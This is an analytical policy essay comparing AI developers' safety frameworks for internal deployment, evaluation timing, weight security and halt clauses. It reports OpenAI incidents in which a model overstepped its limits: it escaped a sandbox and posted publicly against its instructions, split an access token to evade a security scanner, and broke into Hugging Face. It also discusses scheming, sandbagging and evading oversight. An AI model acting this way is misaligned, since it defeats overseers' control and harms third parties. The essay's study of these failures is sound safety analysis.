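Version 3.1 appears to be current. *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* (Rijo, 2026) reported on 23 September that it was still the newest edition, and in October Google assessed its Gemini 4 Argon model against critical and tracked levels.

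### Models that need no safety case

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development, but found that some parts of the work were becoming automated, with people still involved. These findings suggest that Argon had not reached either research level. If so, Google didn't need a safety case for using it internally, although it might still have needed a risk assessment at the stealth level.

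A model can reach the acceleration level only through real research use, so approval can come before staff expand that use, but not before the use that revealed the problem.

Google sets alert thresholds slightly below its critical levels to get earlier warning. When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google analyses the risk and prepares a response, which usually includes safeguards, but it doesn't have to write a safety case yet.

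A model could also reach a research level without Google having to check. Google promises a full capability assessment before it first deploys a new frontier model externally, but sets no such deadline for internal use. It does say it manages risk throughout development "as appropriate".

Google's exemption for misuse thresholds also applies to hacking. If Heron could carry out major cyberattacks but was below the research and stealth levels, staff could use it on internal security systems without approval. OpenAI's cybersecurity clause covers this case if the deployment is large-scale. Many models that are good at hacking may also reach Google's stealth level, because a model that can break into computers might also be able to get around basic oversight, but Google would have to establish that separately.

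### An outside review of Google's scheming case

A footnote to Google's definition of a safety case cites a May 2025 paper by Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind. They argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims its developer did not intend. They considered the risk that a model used inside the company might sabotage code, research or decisions.

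Their case depends on two claims:

1. To cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need situational awareness and also the ability to hide its actions as well as the most skilled people can.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of these abilities, according to its results on test tasks.

If both claims are true, the model can't cause severe harm by scheming, whatever its aims. Google therefore doesn't have to prove that the model is aligned, which is much harder.

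*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) reports a review of the argument from outside the company. Six reviewers each spent about one day a week on it for three months. They used Assurance 2.0, a safety engineering method in which reviewers break a case into claims and evidence and look for doubts that could overturn it.

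The reviewers first read the paper separately, to avoid influencing one another. They then worked out how an internal model might cause severe harm, weighed Google's evidence and wrote three counter-arguments. Google clarified its main claim beforehand and had a chance to comment on a draft, but otherwise the reviewers relied on published material.

They couldn't determine whether Google meant "internal deployment" to cover only Google DeepMind or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and products such as Search, Android and Chrome. The paper also didn't specify which teams would use the model, what tools it would have or who would oversee it. Google's April glossary refers to "Google employees", which suggests the whole company, but it doesn't specify the teams, tools or oversight.

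Barrett and colleagues also challenged the claim that a model would need exceptional stealth to cause severe harm, which rested on Google's assumption that ordinary oversight stops all but the most skilled people from doing so. They gave two counterexamples. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost the UK alone an estimated $2 billion or more. In August 2012, faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders into the market in 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million.

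Knight Capital is a weak example, because its loss was below the $1 billion that the reviewers used as a threshold for severe harm. Both cases were also accidents, so they don't show that a scheming model would succeed. But the CrowdStrike case shows that a single bad change can cause enormous damage if it goes through a system with enough access. A model in that position might only need to get one harmful change past review, rather than deceive people for months.

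The reviewers found Google's test results moderately convincing evidence of what Gemini 2.5 Pro could do on the tested tasks, but only weak evidence that it would lack the relevant abilities in real use. The tests of situational awareness were narrow, and the stealth tests overlapped more than their number suggested. Google also hadn't ruled out sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse than it can.

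Google's comparison with human employees also raised the problem that AI systems work faster than people, can repeat the same error across many copies, and may produce more than anyone can check. Reviewers may also trust the model too much or stop paying attention to alerts. The safety case depends heavily on how good this oversight is, even though it is supposed to be about what the model can't do.

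The case could also become outdated quickly. Google expected it to hold into the near future, but the model is safe because it lacks certain abilities, and Google is trying to improve some of them, such as planning, awareness of context and understanding what people believe, because they make a model more useful. The reviewers wanted Google to state what evidence would invalidate the case.

The reviewers also praised Google for publishing an unusually explicit argument and its tests, and considered the weaknesses typical of the field. They judged the paper by the standard for a deployment decision, although they couldn't tell whether Google had used it for one or meant it only as research. If it was only research, some omissions, such as the lack of a formal hazard analysis, are easier to excuse.

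Google's own approvers would have some of the information the reviewers lacked, including who uses a model and what it can access. But this information wouldn't make the tests better evidence of how the model behaves in real work, or support the assumption about stealth. People inside the company may also find it harder to question an argument that their colleagues made and their employer wants to be right.

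An argument from inability will probably be least useful when Google has to write a safety case. A model that can do the work of a team of AI researchers is much less likely to lack the planning and awareness that scheming requires. Google would then have to show that its oversight works against a capable model or that the model is aligned, both of which are harder than pointing to poor test scores.

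Outside review need not delay internal use for long. The six reviewers put in about four person-months, which the same team could have done in less than three weeks working full time. For Heron, that would fit between the first staff tests in February and company-wide access in March. They did only one round, without a reply from Google followed by further questions, and a real approval would probably need more. But they identified several of the most serious doubts in their first reading, before they began the detailed analysis.

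## When staff get access before testing is finished

A safety case or an outside review can keep a risky model away from staff only if the company waits for the result. METR lists the timing of evaluations as a common element of safety frameworks, and gives testing before deployment, during training and after deployment as examples. The three main developers use different triggers for testing, and none of their frameworks clearly requires staff to wait until testing is finished.

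### What starts an evaluation

Under version 2.2 of its policy, from May 2025, Anthropic had to fully evaluate any model that was "notably more capable" than the last one it had fully evaluated. A model met that description if it had at least 4 times the effective compute (computing power, adjusted for better methods), or if six months' worth of fine-tuning and similar improvements had accumulated. A model below both limits needed no further testing unless the Responsible Scaling Officer ordered a full evaluation.

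Anthropic always compared a model with the last one it had fully evaluated, so small increases in effective compute added up. A model with 3 times the effective compute of the last fully evaluated model could skip the full evaluation, but a successor with 3 times as much again would be at 9 times and would need one.

The pace of progress determined which limit applied first. At 9-fold yearly growth, the example in Anthropic's current policy, models would take about seven and a half months to reach the 4-fold compute limit, so the six-month limit would apply first. At 81-fold growth, which is double that pace, they would reach the compute limit in less than four months. The compute limit therefore made testing more frequent when progress sped up.

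The original time limit was three months. Anthropic extended it to six months in October 2024 because the shorter limit had led its teams to prioritize frequent evaluations over more comprehensive testing and better methods.

Version 3.4 has neither limit. Anthropic now reports test results in its Risk Reports, which are due every three to six months, or in the 30-day analysis of a riskier internal model. It can test more often than it reports, but the reporting schedule stays the same even if models improve faster. At 81-fold annual growth, models could advance by a factor of 3 to 9 between reports.

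The main trigger in OpenAI's 2025 framework is a planned deployment, including the internal deployment of a significant new agent. A significant change in how OpenAI deploys an existing model is also a trigger if the earlier reports no longer reasonably apply as a result. OpenAI's examples are allowing fine-tuning, releasing the weights and adding major features. Expanding access to a model from one research team to the whole company might also qualify, but OpenAI doesn't mention it. The framework has no trigger based on elapsed time or compute growth.

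Google promises to fully assess a new frontier model before it first releases the model outside the company. For later versions of the same model, it runs a lighter check after a round of post-training, the stage that follows a model's basic training. Staff compare the new version with the last one they fully assessed, using information such as its size and its scores on general benchmarks. Before releasing the new version, Google has to repeat the full assessment only if the improvement could undermine its reasons for considering the risk acceptable.

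### When the decision is due

Under version 2.2, Anthropic wanted to finish testing and make its capability determination "ideally" within about a month of a model reaching either limit. It is unclear whether employees could use the model during that month. The policy's rules for safe use covered employees, and the policy allowed Anthropic to "deploy or store" a model that was far enough below the thresholds or had the stricter safeguards. Read literally, this condition would have stopped Anthropic from storing an untested model. But Anthropic had to store a model to test it, so the condition can't have applied in full from the first day and is weak evidence that staff had to wait.

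Anthropic had a cautious rule for uncertain test results. If it couldn't show that a model was sufficiently far below a threshold, it would treat the model as having crossed it. But this rule applied after the tests, so it did little about staff access in the weeks before.

Anthropic's current policy sets no date for a determination about an internal model and doesn't require tests before staff get access. The Responsible Scaling Officer's duties include approving "relevant" deployment decisions on the basis of risk assessments. Those decisions could include internal deployments, but Anthropic doesn't say which decisions are relevant.

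OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can ask experts to investigate further, but the framework sets no deadline for them and doesn't specify whether staff may use the model in the meantime. It does commit OpenAI to start work on safeguards when a model appears likely to cross a threshold, even before a formal determination.

OpenAI went further with Astra, extending monitoring 25 days before it confirmed the Critical rating. If it had waited for confirmation, Astra would have gone without the extended monitoring for most of August.

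Google has no deadline for assessing a model that only its staff use. Small groups of trusted testers outside the company can try a model before the full assessment, provided Google's approvers would accept the risk even if the model had reached a threshold. Google has no equivalent rule for employees, so it may be able to give an unassessed model to thousands of staff without the formal decision it needs for a dozen outside testers.

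### A ten-week example

Suppose the developer of Heron, the hypothetical model from earlier sections, finishes a checkpoint of Heron's successor in week 0. All staff can use it from week 2. The full evaluation ends in week 8, and the company releases the model in week 10.

| Rules | Week 0: checkpoint ready | Week 2: company-wide use | Week 10: release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 2.2 | Preliminary check, then full tests if the model has reached either limit | Rules for safe use cover staff | Board and trust must know of the decision first |
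| Anthropic, version 3.4 | Nothing | Nothing, unless Anthropic determines that the risks are significantly higher | Published analysis, if the model is significantly more capable |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Nothing, unless OpenAI forecasts a severe risk during development | Automated tests first, if the model is a significant new agent | Automated tests first |
| Google, version 3.1 | Lighter check, if this is a new version of an assessed model | Approval for high-risk uses, if Google already knows that the model has reached a relevant level | Full assessment first |

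Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy has the earliest duty. The period it sets could start before week 0, because Anthropic planned to track effective compute during the first stage of training. If the model reached the limit in week 0, the determination would ideally come soon after week 4. An evaluation that ended in week 8 would take about twice as long as Anthropic wanted, but this would be hard to call a breach because the policy qualifies its deadline with "ideally".

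Under version 3.4, the analysis's due date again depends on when the company makes its determination. The analysis is due soon after week 6 if the company decides in week 2, but not until after week 12 if it waits for the full results. By then, the release will probably have required an analysis anyway.

OpenAI's rules apply in week 2 only if the successor is an agent that substantially advances the frontier, although the company's November 2026 account adds a safety review before any model is deployed internally. Google's rules may require nothing until week 10. Its approval process for high-risk internal uses starts once a model is found to have reached a relevant level, which in this example doesn't happen until week 8.

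The successor is therefore in company-wide use for six weeks before anyone has the full results. Anthropic also took six weeks to publish its risk analysis of Mythos Preview after staff began using the model. If the evaluation shows that the successor is dangerous, the company can withdraw it, but code it wrote during those six weeks may already be in the training pipeline. Anthropic's current policy requires a later review of the decision to deploy such a model internally, but not of the work the model did.

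### What companies told the Future of Life Institute

In 2025, the Future of Life Institute surveyed OpenAI, xAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the Chinese developer Z.ai. Three companies answered its question about the timing of outside safety tests, each differently. One company's outside tests finished after broad internal deployment, and another's finished before. The third had completed all its outside tests for situational awareness, scheming and cyberattacks before broad internal deployment, but not necessarily its other outside tests.

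The institute also asked how much safety testing companies required before broad internal use. OpenAI quoted its framework's rule that Critical models need safeguards during development, and added that it had no such models. One other company had no formal requirements for internal deployment, and another said it required the same effort for internal and external deployment.

As safeguards, two companies restricted access to versions of their models that rarely refuse requests. One of them also had protections against misuse while the model was running, and the other kept logs of internal use for at least 30 days. A third company replied that its approach depended on the product, the type of harm and the use. None of the companies that answered selected the options for analysing all internal use for abnormal activity or monitoring it live. Those two measures would help most if a model turned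 out to be misaligned before testing had finished.

These are the companies' own descriptions, and the timing question doesn't distinguish a company whose outside testers finished one day after staff got access from one whose testers finished three months after. An answer of "before" also doesn't show that the results influenced the decision to give staff access.

Written answers can also leave out relevant rules. OpenAI's reply mentioned only models at the Critical level, although the company's framework already required protection against misalignment for large-scale internal deployment of models at the High level in cybersecurity.

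### A model OpenAI withdrew from its staff

OpenAI's account of 20 July 2026 is the most detailed public description of what can go wrong during early internal use. It concerns a general-purpose model that had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a long-standing claim in geometry. OpenAI had designed the model to work alone for very long periods, and a limited group of staff used it under monitoring.

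Earlier models usually stopped when they reached the limits of a sandbox, an isolated environment for running code, but this one often kept looking for a way out. In one case, it was working on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. Its instructions were to post results only to Slack, but the contest's instructions called for a submission on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox and then posted its method on GitHub.

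OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other contestants had already seen it. Six later record-setting entries cited the model's work.

In another case, the model found that other systems had submitted private solutions to its problem and tried to retrieve them. A security scanner blocked the attempt because it detected an access token, a kind of password for software. The model then split the token into two disguised pieces and rejoined them while the program ran. It told the user it was doing this to get past the scanner.

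OpenAI's pre-deployment tests had not caught these failures. The company paused access and built new tests from the incidents. It also trained the model to remember instructions better during long sessions. A new monitor reviews the whole sequence of actions, since each step can look harmless alone. The monitor can pause a session until the user has checked it.

To test the changes, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more misaligned actions than before, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. One of the missed actions was a command that would have shut down every process the model had permission to stop on the machine, but it timed out.

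OpenAI then restored limited access. Several weeks later, it reported no serious circumvention of the safeguards, but it didn't say how long the pause had lasted or how many people had used the model.

By September, OpenAI had added a formal check for Astra. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, described it as "a mandatory alignment-evaluation gate before broader internal deployment". The word "broader" suggests that some staff could use Astra before the check, as they had with the earlier model. Lehane didn't say how Astra did or how long the evaluation took, so it could have been anything from a day of automated tests to a month of expert study.

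### The case for letting staff in early

OpenAI concluded from the July case that no fixed set of tests can reveal everything a model might do. Real work lasts longer than most tests and involves tools and requests that the testers didn't think of. If a small group of monitored employees doesn't find a failure, a much larger group of customers may encounter it next.

Another weakness of tests is that a model may recognise them and behave differently. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) considers this problem and treats monitoring of internal use as a separate source of evidence, alongside fixed tests and deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour. On this view, staff use is part of the evaluation, so a company cannot collect all the evidence before allowing any use.

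The July account supports this argument less than it first appears. OpenAI says the GitHub incident happened during "an internal evaluation", and the attempt to retrieve other systems' solutions looks more like a benchmark task than office work. Longer tests in a better sandbox might have found both failures before any employee relied on the model. But OpenAI may not have known it needed such tests until it saw how a persistent model behaved.

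### The case against

Mowshowitz praised OpenAI for pausing access and publishing the details, but he objected to how it restored access. OpenAI reported that its safeguards caught more misaligned actions, when he had hoped to read that the model now rarely attempted them. He accepts monitoring as a second line of defence, but thinks that if models still try to get around restrictions, it will fail as they get better at avoiding it.

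His objection matters for early access in general, because a company can learn only from the failures it notices. The model in the July case posted its work on a public website and told its user how it was evading the scanner. Mowshowitz noted that a model might also escape for reasons that nobody discovers. Limited use would then reassure a company about the models that should worry it most. He also warned that correcting each visible failure in training could teach a model to hide its misalignment.

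Staff also can't reverse some failures after finding them. OpenAI could close the GitHub submission, but the other contestants already knew the method. This leak was harmless and even useful to them, but it would have been harmful if the model had published security flaws or part of its own weights.

A pause also disrupts more work as more people come to depend on a model. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon, quoted by Mowshowitz, thought it a good sign that the company had withdrawn "a well loved system" even though this slowed its own research. OpenAI made that decision while access was still limited, and it would have been harder if every team had built the model into its daily work.

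The two sides disagree less about the first few users than it may seem. OpenAI argues for limited, monitored use, and the evidence from July comes from that kind of use. Neither justifies giving a barely tested model to the whole company, as in week 2 of the example.

### What a rule would need

A rule could treat limited and company-wide access as separate decisions, which would allow early use while preventing most of the harm. Before anyone used the model for real work, it would have to pass a short set of tests, including long tasks and situations based on earlier incidents. A small group could then use it while the full evaluation continued.

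The size of the group matters less than what the model can access. Thirty engineers could learn a lot from a model that had no permission to change training code, security systems or the tools that monitor it. Someone would need to watch whole sessions and have the authority to stop them. OpenAI has set out such a procedure for some of its work. If its safety, security and research teams can't confirm within 30 minutes that a critical alert is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity.

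Until testing is finished, the company should assume that the model has crossed any threshold that hasn't been ruled out. Google's approvers already have to assume this when they consider access for small groups of outside testers, and version 2.2 of Anthropic's framework applied the same assumption when test results were inconclusive. If the assumption held from the first day staff had access, the company would no longer benefit from delaying a determination.

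The full evaluation also needs a deadline that the company can't postpone. It would work better to set the deadline from the first real use by staff than from a determination, since a log can show when use began. If the deadline passed without a result, access would stay limited or end. After a pause, the company would have to show both that the model attempts fewer harmful actions and that its monitors catch more of them, which would answer Mowshowitz's main objection.

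The same protections have to cover testing. The OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face during a test. At the time, OpenAI's monitoring focused on internal deployments and frontier training runs and didn't cover every use of tools, so keeping a model in testing for longer would not have made it safe.

In the ten-week example, the small group would start in week 2 and everyone else would wait until after week 8, so the company would lose six weeks of wider use. If it replaced its best internal model every four months, that would be about a third of each model's time as the best one available. This would be a serious loss for a company that relies on its models for research, though staff could keep using the previous model in the meantime. Monitoring also takes computing power, by OpenAI's estimate roughly 20 percent of the amount used to run the monitored models.

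Anthropic's old target of about a month would be a reasonable deadline for many models if it were firm. A firm deadline might bring back the problem Anthropic described in 2024, when frequent deadlines left its teams too little time for thorough testing. But under this rule, a team that needed more time could take it and keep access limited to the thirty engineers.

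## Weight security as the safeguard that applies without release

Limiting a model to thirty engineers controls who uses it inside the company, but it doesn't stop someone from copying the model and running it elsewhere. Weight security addresses that danger by protecting the model's weights against theft or unauthorised copying. It is also the safeguard that the three main developers most clearly extend to models they haven't released to customers.

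### Why possession is enough

A thief can take a model's weights as soon as they exist. For Heron, the hypothetical model from earlier sections, that is in January, two months before the whole company can use it and five months before release. A security rule that took effect only at release, or even at internal deployment, would leave the weights unprotected during training.

Stolen weights are also more dangerous than the product customers use, because someone who has the weights can train away the model's refusals and run it without filters, and the developer can't cut off their access by closing an account. Google cites the removal of safeguards as a reason for its security rules. In 2023, OpenAI similarly based the level of security on a model's score before safeguards were applied.

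The clauses therefore apply to a model that the developer merely possesses. Google exempts internal use from its misuse safeguards but not from its security condition, which also covers further development. OpenAI requires "appropriate security controls" for a High model while the model is still in development.

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, from May 2025, went furthest. If a model needed the stricter security standard and Anthropic couldn't meet it immediately, the company could use a stopgap that gave the same protection, such as storing the weights in a single-purpose, isolated network. If no stopgap worked, Anthropic promised to delete the weights. That duty, which version 3.4 does not contain, would have applied even to a model that no customer or employee had ever used.

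### The five RAND levels

The usual scale for weight security comes from the research organisation RAND. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Nevo, Karpur and colleagues defined five security levels by the attackers that each should be able to stop:

| Level | Strongest attackers it should usually stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional criminals looking for easy targets |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
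| SL4 | Leading states' hacking agencies in their routine operations |
| SL5 | The most capable states, when the theft is a top priority |

Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report, puts the number of distinct ways to attack weights at 38 in its summary, *Securing AI Model Weights*. The researchers estimated how feasible each was for different kinds of attacker.

The difference between SL4 and SL5 depends partly on how hard a state tries to steal the weights, which a developer can't know in advance. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a paper on what the highest level would require, describes attackers whose expertise is years ahead of anything public.

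A RAND level is a goal, and companies can choose different ways to reach it. Google adopts RAND's goals but not its list of concrete measures, which RAND offers only as information. This is reasonable in a field where attacks change quickly, but it means that outsiders can't confirm a level by checking controls against a list, so someone has to test the security by trying to break in.

### Which abilities trigger which level

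Only Google attaches a RAND-based level to each of its critical thresholds. The other developers' rules need some translation:

| Developer | Ability that triggers the rule | Security against theft |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 2.2 | Helping people with basic training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, or doing all of an entry-level researcher's work | ASL-3, roughly between SL2 and SL3 |
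| Anthropic, version 2.2 | Substantially helping a state's weapons programme, or dramatically speeding up AI progress | ASL-4 or higher, against state-level attackers |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 (recommendation for the industry) | Replacing the scarce experts needed for new chemical or biological weapons, or automating research | Roughly SL4 |
| OpenAI, High | Biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or self-improvement | OpenAI's own list of controls |
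| OpenAI, Critical | The same three categories | Not yet specified |
| Google, version 3.1 | Weapons, cyberattacks or harmful manipulation | Level 2+ |
| Google, version 3.1 | Substantially accelerating AI progress | Level 3 |
| Google, version 3.1 | Automating the work of any team improving AI | Level 4 |

Anthropic defined ASL-3 by the attackers it had to withstand, which were organised cybercrime groups, terrorist organisations, corporate spies and states using broad, untargeted methods. It did not have to withstand states that singled out Anthropic, or the ten or so non-state groups with comparable resources. ASL-3 covered the crime syndicates in SL3 but only some of the insiders.

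In version 3.4, Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections for models that could help people with basic training make chemical or biological weapons. It lists SL4 security only among the recommendations that it can't commit to following alone. For automated research, its own plan is to complete ambitious research projects on defending against the world's best-resourced attackers, which may prove valuable but don't set a security standard. Version 2.2 required at least ASL-4 security at a similar threshold, a doubling of the pace of AI progress.

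The SL4 recommendation may also be too low for its stated purpose. Anthropic wants to ensure that no team, even one backed by a top-tier state, becomes significantly more dangerous by stealing such a model. SL5 is the level meant to stop those states when they try their hardest. But Anthropic would adjust the requirement to the strongest attackers outside a credible industry-wide safety regime, so SL4 might be enough if the most capable states had joined one.

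OpenAI lists security practices rather than naming a RAND level. For a High model, these practices include encryption, approval by several people for changes to critical infrastructure, security staff on call at all hours, and independent audits. The list is the same for all three categories, so OpenAI's minimum for a model that speeds up AI research is no higher than for one that helps with pathogens.

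OpenAI's governance framework of May 2026 gives more detail on weight security. It describes encrypting weights in storage and in transit, requiring more than one person to approve access, and keeping detailed logs. These measures protect "unreleased model weights", which probably means any weights OpenAI hasn't published. That would include Heron's weights in March, as well as those of a model that customers can use only through a product.

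Astra is an example of security rules taking effect before release. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company was strengthening the containment of its more capable models and the protection and encryption of their weights before it confirmed the Critical rating.

Google recommended SL2 for its misuse thresholds until April 2026, when it moved to SL2+. The higher level adds measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers, such as a dedicated insider-risk team, background checks for staff with sensitive access and reviews of training data for signs of tampering. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomes the change as especially valuable now that more people recognise insiders as a serious risk for AI companies.

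Google also explains why it doesn't recommend a higher security level for these abilities. It thinks the people who would gain most from help with a weapon are unlikely to be capable of a serious theft. States might want a model that is good at hacking, but Google expects automated defences to limit the damage and thinks higher security would harm innovation too much. The argument about weapons is weaker if the thief and the user are different people, since a skilled criminal group could steal the weights and then sell them or post them online.

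For research automation, Google worries that a thief with enough computing power could use the model to build far more capable ones. It recommends only Level 3 for the acceleration threshold, partly because it expects the speed-up to come from many models working within the company's systems, which would make one set of weights less valuable to a thief.

These levels are recommendations. Google can accept weaker security if it judges the protection adequate, for instance because it matches the protection of similar models. It can also decide that the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the risks. Google says Level 4 "must be taken on by the frontier AI field as a whole".

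SL4 would be a large step for most companies. In *Security*, an undated talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker estimated that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3. The most advanced were perhaps starting on some of SL4. Companies don't publish this information, so the estimate is hard to check.

### The insiders Anthropic left out

Anthropic's list of attackers for ASL-3 includes "internal employees", but a footnote narrows this. Before May 2025, the standard explicitly excluded only insiders who were both highly sophisticated and compromised by a state. Version 2.2 excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised insiders.

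Anthropic defined "sophisticated" insiders by their access rather than their skill. An employee is a sophisticated insider if they have continuing access to systems that process model weights, or can request temporary access. Everyone else is a "basic" insider. The standard therefore covered only insiders without this access, regardless of their skill.

Anthropic gave a reason for each of the two abilities that triggered ASL-3. For weapons, it was mainly worried about large numbers of people using an unguarded model. It thought this was more likely through a universal jailbreak (a technique that gets past a model's refusals on almost any subject) than through theft. It added that relatively few employees might be able to steal a model, so they didn't significantly affect the risk. For automated research, it was worried about sabotage by AI systems, not theft.

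The jailbreak argument is strongest for a model that the public can use. From March to May, Heron has no customers who could jailbreak it, so theft makes up a larger share of the remaining risk from outsiders. The standard excludes the people best placed to steal it. A thief who posted the weights online could also give many people an unguarded model, and Anthropic couldn't recall those copies the way it can fix a jailbreak.

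The exclusion is narrower than it appears, because most employees who use an internal model type requests into an interface and never handle its weights, so they may count as basic insiders. It reduced what Anthropic had to demonstrate but did not necessarily weaken the company's protections. The standard still called for Anthropic to minimise and monitor access to weights, and the company promised to improve its protections against insiders as it prepared for higher levels.

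How much this matters depends on how many people could request access, and the policy gives no number. The added risk was probably small if only twenty engineers whom Anthropic knew well could request it, but the standard left out much of the company if most of the technical staff could. The policy also treats a model in internal use the same way as one already on the market, although the main argument for the exclusion applies only to a model on the market.

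The argument about research has a different weakness, because a misaligned model could itself steal weights. Suppose Heron repairs the company's training systems overnight. It then has continuing access to systems that process weights, and a person with that access would be a sophisticated insider. If Heron were misaligned, it might copy its own weights out of the company. Google counts protection against this among the benefits of weight security. Anthropic has since moved closer to this view. In version 3.4, its plan to log AI development defines insiders as "humans as well as AI systems themselves".

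Version 3.4 no longer lists the attackers that ASL-3 must stop, so it is unclear whether the exclusion still applies. Its recommendation on malicious insiders concerns only models that can automate research, so it doesn't resolve the question.

### A break-in without a theft

The Hugging Face incident of July 2026 shows the limit of weight security. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* reports that during the company's internal cybersecurity tests, models got around the controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards to measure their full abilities, but nobody had instructed them to target Hugging Face.

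OpenAI was running its own models for its own tests, so even perfect protection against weight theft would not have stopped them from causing the harm. Encrypting weights and vetting staff protect against theft, but containing a model while it runs requires different controls, such as cutting its access to the internet.

Companies sometimes put both kinds of control under the same heading. OpenAI's governance framework lists running models in sandboxes among its measures against insider threats. In August 2026, OpenAI described security measures in general as limits on "what AI systems can access or affect". When a developer says a model has "strict security", it can therefore mean protection from thieves, containment of the model or both.

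Neither kind fully deals with misuse by authorised staff. If an engineer with ordinary access asks Heron to plan an attack on a power company, the engineer's identity, device and permissions are all valid. Catching the misuse would require monitoring or filtering the request itself.

Sabotage can also look like normal work. Heron might add a hidden flaw to the code that trains its successor, and the company could guard both models' weights perfectly without finding it. This is a serious gap in OpenAI's rules for a model that is High in self-improvement, because they list only security controls.

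Such a model also produces research results that people can steal without taking its weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* examines how to protect the knowledge behind better AI systems. That knowledge is spread across code, documents, messages and people's memories, and an employee can pass some of it on in a short conversation. If Heron found a way to train models with a tenth of the computing power, a competitor would need only the method to do the same. RAND proposes five separate security levels for this kind of knowledge, but the levels that Google and Anthropic recommend for automated research come from RAND's earlier report on weights.

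## Clauses that halt development

A halt clause requires a developer to stop development, or not continue it, until stated conditions are met. With good enough security, the developer can go on training a dangerous model. In December 2025, METR compared twelve frameworks and found conditions for halting development in eight: those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, G42, Microsoft and NVIDIA. The frameworks of Amazon, Naver and xAI had conditions only for halting deployment.

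Most of these clauses don't mention internal use. They can still restrict it, since staff can't use a model that the company never finishes training, but they do much less to restrict the use of a model that already works.

### What a training halt leaves running

Suppose the developer of Heron, the hypothetical model from earlier sections, finds in April that Heron has crossed its most serious threshold, and halts development. Heron gets no more training, so staff never receive a stronger version. The halt also ends the risk from Heron acting on computers during training. But staff have been using a saved checkpoint since March, and it can still write production code and read internal documents. If the halt applies only to Heron, the checkpoint can also keep helping to train the company's next model.

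Heron may even become more dangerous during the halt. If staff give it new tools in May, they could make it more capable without training it.

Whether these clauses cover internal use therefore depends largely on what "development" means. OpenAI's 2023 beta has no general definition, but a footnote to one sentence describes development as "the spectrum of activities to enhance the technology" and deployment as releasing it "for external impact". If those meanings applied throughout, staff use of a finished checkpoint would be neither. The extra safeguards for Critical models in the April 2025 version seem to cover internal use, as the first section explained, but the order to halt mentions only "further development".

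OpenAI's governance framework of May 2026 allows it to approve a model for "continued development and internal use" if the remaining risk is acceptable. This implies that an unacceptable risk would rule out both, but OpenAI explicitly says only that it won't deploy such a model. The framework also covers internal models only in some cases, for risks that arise when a model gets around oversight.

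### How the clauses differ

| Framework | What triggers the halt | What stops | When work can resume |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, beta | A model reaches critical, or OpenAI forecasts that it will, without enough mitigation | Development that increases capabilities | Mitigations bring the score down to high |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | A model reaches Critical and OpenAI has no safeguard standard for that level | "Further development" | OpenAI has specified the standard |
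| Anthropic, version 2.2 | A model needs ASL-3 security that Anthropic doesn't yet have | Training of models at least as capable | The security is in place and sufficient |
| Meta, February 2025 | A model would uniquely enable a catastrophic scenario, and Meta can't mitigate the risk | Development | Meta has identified adequate mitigations |
| Magic | A model passes a set coding score before tests for dangerous abilities are ready | Further model development | The tests are ready |
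| Microsoft | Microsoft finds a risk it can't sufficiently mitigate | Development and deployment | Mitigation practices catch up with the risk |

The halting clause in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (Beta) could take effect the earliest, because a forecast can trigger it. In one of the framework's examples, staff forecast that a model will reach "critical" risk in cybersecurity within six months. The chief executive agrees, and OpenAI stops training the model until mitigations can keep its risk score at "high" or below. An outside auditor, if OpenAI can find a qualified one, confirms that the mitigations can do this before training takes the model past the critical threshold.

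The beta also exempted "safety-enhancing development". This is sensible, because researchers may need a dangerous model to learn how to control it. But it means some staff keep using the model inside the company throughout the halt.

OpenAI dropped both the score and the explicit exemption in the April 2025 text. That text requires OpenAI to halt development "until we have specified" safeguards and security controls for the Critical level. The wording is nearly identical for all three categories, including self-improvement. Read literally, the halt ends when OpenAI writes the standard, even if nobody has built the safeguards yet. A separate rule then requires safeguards to sufficiently minimise the risk during development.

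In both versions of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's leadership makes the decisions, subject to the board, and the Safety Advisory Group is supposed to recommend measures that disrupt work as little as possible. The beta version described pausing as a "last resort" that might be necessary.

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's framework made halting development depend on security. METR quotes Anthropic's promise to compare each model, during the first stage of training, with any existing model that needed ASL-3 security. If the new model was at least as capable and Anthropic lacked that security, Anthropic would pause training. It also promised to prepare and practise procedures for such a pause.

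The same passage covered models already in use. If there was no adequate stopgap for the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer to approve, Anthropic would "de-deploy" the model and replace it with one below the threshold. Version 2.2's rules for safe use covered employees, so de-deployment probably meant withdrawing the model from staff as well as customers. Of the clauses compared here, this one came closest to ending internal use of an existing checkpoint.

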